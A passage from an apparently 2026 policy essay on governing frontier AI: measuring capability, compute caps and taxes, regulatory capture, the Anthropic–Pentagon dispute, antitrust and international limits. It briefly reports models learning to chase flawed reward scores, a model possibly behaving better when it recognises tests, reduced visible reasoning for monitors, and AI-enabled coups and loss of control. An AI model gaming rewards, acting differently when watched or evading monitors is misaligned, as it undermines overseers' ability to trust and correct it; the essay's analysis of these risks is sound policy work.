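Loss misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Kaplan showed the effect with OpenAI's own models, in figures that Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, also reports:

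| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. A tax on low loss would have had the same flaw, because it would have charged more for GPT-4.5 than for o3.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, add other training goals, or leave its data formatted differently from the test text. Each can make loss look worse without weakening the finished model. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's explanation that the developer would sacrifice little by doing this, because customers and staff don't care about pretraining loss. To look weaker on a capability index, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about it. Davidmanheim partly disagrees,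 and thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game than loss.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that developers who comply with a ban on improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, often on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a flaw in how one of them is scored can teach a model to chase scores in harmful ways. Among four recent Claude models that went through similar later training, scores for bad behaviour in automated tests fell as the pretrained model grew stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan admits this is weak evidence, because the largest model was also the best at recognising tests and may have behaved better when it noticed one.

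OpenAI still has good reason to worry about pretraining, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes this but expects monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, and each has proposed a measure that it already knows how to produce.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability index measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside each company would check the measurements.

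Others who study these measures also disagree. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) supports publishing it but notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A regulator tracking only loss would have concluded that little was happening during that time.

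### Chandeliers by the tonne

Soviet planners often set a factory's target by weight. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could, because each kilogram counted towards the plan. The factories met their targets but wasted metal. Changing the measure could just replace one distortion with another. Alec Nove, a British historian of the Soviet economy, described how sheet glass came out too thick when planners set targets in tonnes and too thin when they set them in square metres.

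The chandelier makers wanted to score high on their measure, while a developer under a limit on ability would want to score low. Customers don't stop the manipulation in either case, because Soviet households had little choice of lamps and AI customers, who have plenty of choice, never see a model's pretraining loss. A private lamp maker that padded its products with metal would have lost sales, and Kaplan's argument for a capability index relies on the same pressure. A planner can therefore use the market to keep its own measure accurate. The pressure is weaker for a model that no customer uses, though the company's own researchers would still notice if the model became worse at their work.

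Measuring several things at once helps. A glass factory with targets for both weight and area would have had fewer ways to cheat. But developers and officials would then have to agree on what to do when a model exceeds only one limit.

### Taxing or trading computing power

The most detailed alternative counts computing power by what companies use it for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing power that AI companies use to improve capabilities, either by law or by voluntary commitment. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but they would exempt some narrow safety research and product development. They would also exempt computing power that serves outside users, because wide access spreads both influence and information about what models can do. They would count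 doubtful cases as capabilities work and would not worry much about activities that use little computing power.

They propose a cap, but a government could tax the same count. Weitzman's formula gives some reason to prefer the tax, because a limit on overall pace is not meant to keep development below a single sharp threshold, so harm should rise fairly gradually with each extra unit. But the link between value and danger favours the cap. With B″ at −1, the tax in the earlier example remains better only if an unexpected rise in the value of computing power increases its harm by less than a quarter as much. That seems unlikely, since a more valuable model is usually a more capable one, so a cap looks safer.

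Tradable permits would make a cap on computing power cheaper to meet. Suppose two developers each have permits for 30 units, and it turns out that one more unit would be worth 21 to the first, while the second would lose only 19 by giving one up. If the second sells the first a permit, together they are 2 better off and total use does not change. This works well for carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whoever emits it. With AI, the buyer may be the leading developer, and moving a unit from a laggard to the leader may bring a dangerous model closer. A government could limit how many permits one company may hold, but that would also block some beneficial trades.

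Companies would be tempted to relabel capabilities research as safety research under either a tax or a cap. Each unit a company hides saves it 20 under the tax, and under the cap lets it use one more unit, which is also worth 20 on average. Either policy would need auditors who can tell what the computers are being used for. They could start from the snapshot Anthropic has published of how it allocates its computing power.

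Poor measurement gives developers the same reason to cheat under a tax as under a cap, but a tax requires a better scale. To tax ability, a government would have to decide how much more to charge for a model that scores 186 points than for one that scores 179, and it has no basis for the figure. A cap requires only one threshold to be roughly right, but if that threshold is in the wrong place, the government may permit a disaster or forbid something harmless.

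A planner can also use judgement when measurements fail. If evaluators can no longer follow what a model is doing, a regulator can refuse to let development continue even though the model's score is below the limit. A tax collector would still have to convert the same finding into a sum of money. Poor measurement does more damage to plans that depend on fine adjustments, such as a schedule that lets AI advance by a set number of points each year. Nor is poor measurement a reason to leave the matter to the market, since without a tax or liability developers pay nothing for the risk to outsiders, which almost nobody in this dispute thinks is zero.

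## What a planner could get wrong and how far its plan could reach

A planner that measured AI risk perfectly might still use its power for something other than safety. Its plan might also achieve little if developers in other countries ignored it. Both are serious objections to planning, but markets have similar problems. Private companies also have interests other than safety, and a race between them does nothing to slow their rivals abroad.

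### Regulators and politicians with other aims

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain so much influence over their regulator that its rules serve them instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because the regulator may depend on the companies for information, recruit its staff from them and hear from their lobbyists every week.

Suppose that each year a licensing rule costs 100 million customers $5 each in higher prices and earns four developers an extra $100 million each. Customers lose $500 million and developers gain $400 million, so the rule does more harm than good. But few people will spend an afternoon fighting over $5, while each developer would pay millions to keep the rule.

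The Trump administration suspected something similar when it dismissed the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging". CBS News reported that OpenAI supports the compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act. This could raise the same suspicion, because a company might support such a law either to improve safety or to reduce competition. But the bill's heaviest duties would fall on the largest developers, so it would do little to keep out newcomers. Companies' influence over details, such as which verifiers the government licenses, would be harder to notice.

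Elections also shorten a planner's time horizon. If a limit on AI cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent, it has only about a 4 per cent chance of preventing one during a four-year term, and nobody would know if it did. Voters would notice slower growth much sooner. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged major safety legislation unlikely until there had been serious incidents. After an accident, politicians may instead ban too much.

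Executives who own shares may look further ahead, because a share price reflects profits expected many years from now. But the share price doesn't reflect harm to people the company will never have to compensate.

### From control of AI to control of everything else

Hayek warned in *The Road to Serfdom* that whoever controls economic resources also decides which aims people can pursue. An agency that only blocks dangerous models has little of this power, but one that decided who could use the most capable AI, and for what, would have much more, especially once AI did most of the work in the economy.

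Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economists who modelled whether AI favours central ownership, describe how economic centralisation can turn into political power. Companies with large profits to protect can spend more on lobbying, and research the two economists cite found that American policy follows the wishes of elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Companies whose AI searches and summarises the news can also influence what people believe. Over time, people may invest less in education if AI makes it less rewarding, and so become less able to take part in politics.

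They conclude that the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account. Law can also keep decisions dispersed even when centralising them would be more efficient. Merger rules can keep companies separate, rights to move data can help new competitors, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot to stay in charge.

AI may also weaken an older check on rulers, who have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay or leak. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could seize power if AI did the work of soldiers and officials. They worry that heads of AI companies, as well as heads of state, could do this.

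### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested how an American government would use its power over a frontier developer. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, was already using Anthropic's Claude models under a contract that limited how it could use them. The department had cleared the company for top-secret work and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

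That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop the limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
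| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars defence contractors from doing business with the company |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 27 August | A district judge in California rules for Anthropic |
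| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the government in the other case |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear that case |

Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with one of two penalties. The department could label the company a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) pointed out that one threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the other its product as essential to it.

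Amodei argued that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law has not caught up with surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Enough analysts could always have combined these records into a picture of one person's life, but AI could do this for everyone.

The government's defenders also had a serious argument against a vital military supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its technology (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Yet the department could have protected its authority by buying from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

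In the California case, Judge Rita Lin agreed that the department could choose its suppliers but found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. They had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, and at one point wrote that the two sides were "very close".

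*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Washington court voted two to one to uphold a label issued under a different law. The majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions, and that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks government users wanted done. Lin had given such refusals less weight. In the incident the government cited most, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

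At the hearing in May, two judges had stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is true of every frontier developer's models, so a government could use the same reason to exclude any developer. The appeals court may yet change its position. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

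The dispute supports the fear that a planner may have aims other than safety, because the government used its power to demand fewer limits on AI. The government used powers it already had, so the dispute does not show that society would be safer without a planner. But new powers would give it more leverage. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and judges might be as reluctant to question that finding as the Washington court was to question Hegseth's.

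Competition protected both sides to some extent. The Pentagon could turn to other developers, and Anthropic could survive on revenue from its other customers while it went to court.

### A single national project

If the government owned the only frontier laboratory, neither side would have that protection. Supporters of a national project accept this because they think the project would end the race between American companies and its managers would answer to elected officials instead of shareholders.

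A single project might also be easier to guard. If four developers each have a 10 per cent chance a year of losing a model to thieves, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses a model in a given year is 34 per cent. For a single project with equally good security, it would be 10 per cent. But the project would attract more determined thieves, and a successful theft would give them everything the four companies had discovered.

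Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If the United States openly tried to build superintelligence first, China could not safely wait to see whether it succeeded. China might start its own project or sabotage the American one, for example with cyberattacks on its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that each country's ability to disable the other's project would deter both from seeking dominance. That deterrence would depend on each government seeing what the other was building and not mistaking ordinary research for a bid for dominance.

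Countries outside an international project, perhaps including China, would still have reason to fear it, though it might seem less threatening. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar use the satellite organisation Intelsat as their model for such a project. The United States initially held about 61 per cent of Intelsat's shares, but major decisions also needed votes from other members. Similar rules would prevent any one government from controlling an AI project alone.

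The United States has nationalised a dangerous technology before. In 1946 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly over the material for nuclear weapons and reactors. After Congress allowed private reactors in 1954, the commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics complained that it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A national AI project that inspected its own models would have the same conflict of interest, and there would be no rival laboratory to compare it with.

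Without a planner, a few executives would make many of the same decisions. Anthropic's two limits may have been wise, but another company's may not be, and the public can't vote on them. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the ten largest American companies now account for about 38 per cent of the stock market's value, double their share in 2010. Customers, staff and courts can restrain a developer while it has close competitors. If one company pulled far ahead, perhaps because its AI was improving itself, it could hold as much power as a national project, with no formal duty to answer to voters.

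### What competitors may agree on

When the leading developers endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, they had no legal protection for acting together. Amodei wanted the government to help, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety.

President Trump refused to support an AI slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that whoever wins with AI wins. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail needed was "a strong and smart president". Such a guardrail would last only as long as the president's term.

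Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The four subscribers who filed the antitrust suit on 18 September cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

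The subscribers' lawsuit relies almost entirely on public statements, and they do not deny that the safety concerns are real. According to the Associated Press, they accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to the companies agreeing to slow down together.

American law makes the same distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself, and judge most other agreements by their effect on competition.

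| What competing developers do | How American antitrust law usually treats it |
|---|---|
| Each decides separately to slow down | Lawful, even if each expects the others to follow |
| They jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Lawful, as a petition to the government |
| They obey a speed limit set by law | Lawful |
| They share test methods or warn one another of security flaws | Usually lawful, if they do not also share commercial plans |
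| They adopt a common safety standard | Depends on whether it excludes rivals or restricts products more than necessary |
| They agree to improve or release models more slowly | Risky, because a court may see it as a limit on output |

Amodei's essay and the replies to it could belong in the first row or the last. Executives who separately announce support for caution have not necessarily agreed to anything, but weeks of private talks make an agreement easier to infer. No court has decided the question yet, and the uncertainty may also discourage companies from sharing safety information even when doing so would be lawful.

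### Developers outside the plan

Even a lawful agreement between American companies would not bind their rivals abroad. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them without the developer's permission. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

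Suppose American developers cut their pace to half of what it is now. If Chinese developers continue at the full present pace, they catch up by half a month every month, so a three-month lead disappears in six months. It lasts longer if something slows them too:

| Chinese developers' pace, compared with the full present pace | How long a three-month American lead lasts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months |
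| 75% | 12 months |
| 60% | 30 months |
| 50% | Indefinitely |

The real lead may be longer, because American companies have stronger models they have not released. Chinese developers may also slow down without being forced to, since some train their models partly on answers from American models.

Controls on AI chips are the main way the United States can slow Chinese companies further. They had avoided earlier controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

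*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's pace would halve, as in the last row of the table. That assumption probably overstates the slowdown, because Moonshot could put more improvement into each release, find more efficient methods or eventually buy better Chinese chips. The rule also gives American developers more time without requiring them to use any of it for safety.

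A government cannot use chip rules to recall a model that people have already downloaded. If an open-weight model proved dangerous, the government could punish the company that released it and order websites to remove it, but copies would remain on private computers around the world. A plan to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation therefore has to reach every developer capable of building a model with that ability before any of them releases one.

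That would require an agreement with China. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

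The essay weakens the claim that China's leaders would never consider a limit, though it is not an offer to stop, and Chinese officials may find such warnings useful while American companies are ahead. If both governments fear a disaster that would hurt them both, they may be in the same position as two developers who would each be careful if they could trust the other. Garekar describes a White House that sees AI mainly as a contest with China. Each country can cite the other as a reason to hurry.

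### What nuclear arms control achieved

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for such an agreement. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Most of the world has since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty is only part of the reason there aren't more, since alliances, cost and public disgust also discouraged countries from acquiring them.

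The treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, from building nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The treaty also did not stop the Soviet-American arms race. The number of warheads worldwide rose from about 40,000 when countries signed the treaty to about 70,000 by 1986. Later agreements and the end of the Cold War helped reduce the number to around 12,000, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

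A similar record for AI would be valuable if the danger came from many countries each having a powerful model, but much less valuable if one uncontrolled model could cause a global catastrophe. Nine nuclear powers have so far avoided nuclear war because each fears retaliation. That fear might not deter an AI system that its developers cannot control, and it would not deter a developer that did not realise it was taking the risk.

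AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on something scarce. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, just as few countries can enrich uranium. But the amount of highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb stays at roughly 25 kilograms, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling. If uranium requirements fell threefold every year, 25 kilograms would be enough for 27 bombs after three years, and inspectors would have to look for amounts of less than a kilogram. A stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can also be copied without limit.

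Commercial value also makes AI harder to restrict. Governments could give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, because inspectors can tell fuel for most reactors from material for a bomb. But the same AI model may design a medicine for one user and a toxin for another. A treaty on AI would therefore probably have to limit the most capable models themselves, including their peaceful uses, a larger sacrifice than most countries made under the nuclear treaty.

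In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries didn't agree on their first major limit, a partial ban on nuclear tests, until 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. AI developers and governments may not get such a clear warning, or as many years to agree on limits.

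### Which mistakes people could undo

Planners and racing companies can both make mistakes that last.

| Mistake | Could people undo it later? |
|---|---|
| A planner sets a limit that is too strict | Yes, by relaxing it, but not for patients who died waiting for a cure |
| A planner lets favoured companies shape its rules | Usually, through elections, lawsuits and new rules, though some competitors may be gone |
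| A planner slows its own country while a hostile one goes ahead | Perhaps, if it notices before the other country's lead becomes decisive |
| One government controls the only advanced AI and abuses it | Perhaps not, if AI has replaced the people who could have resisted |
| Racing companies cause an accident of moderate size | Mostly, through repairs and damages, but not for the dead |
| A racing company releases the weights of a dangerous model | No, because nobody can recall every copy |
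| One racing company gains overwhelming power | Perhaps, if the government is still strong enough to break it up |
| A race ends in people losing control of AI | Perhaps never |

The worst mistakes of a race and of a single national project are both likely to be permanent. A planner that only licenses models or limits the pace of several private developers is more likely to make mistakes that people can correct. The main exception is falling behind a hostile country, so how much a planner can safely slow development depends on how far ahead its developers are and whether other countries will slow down too.

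Corrections can still take too long. Anthropic waited six months for Lin's ruling, twice Raschka's estimate of the lead over open-weight models, and the other case was still open after eight months. A developer could therefore lose its place at the frontier before a court reversed a mistaken order. Limits that expire unless the planner justifies them again, like the 90-day orders in the FRONTIER Act, would shorten such mistakes. But a dangerous model would not necessarily become safer in 90 days, and letting a sound limit lapse under industry pressure could be an irreversible mistake.
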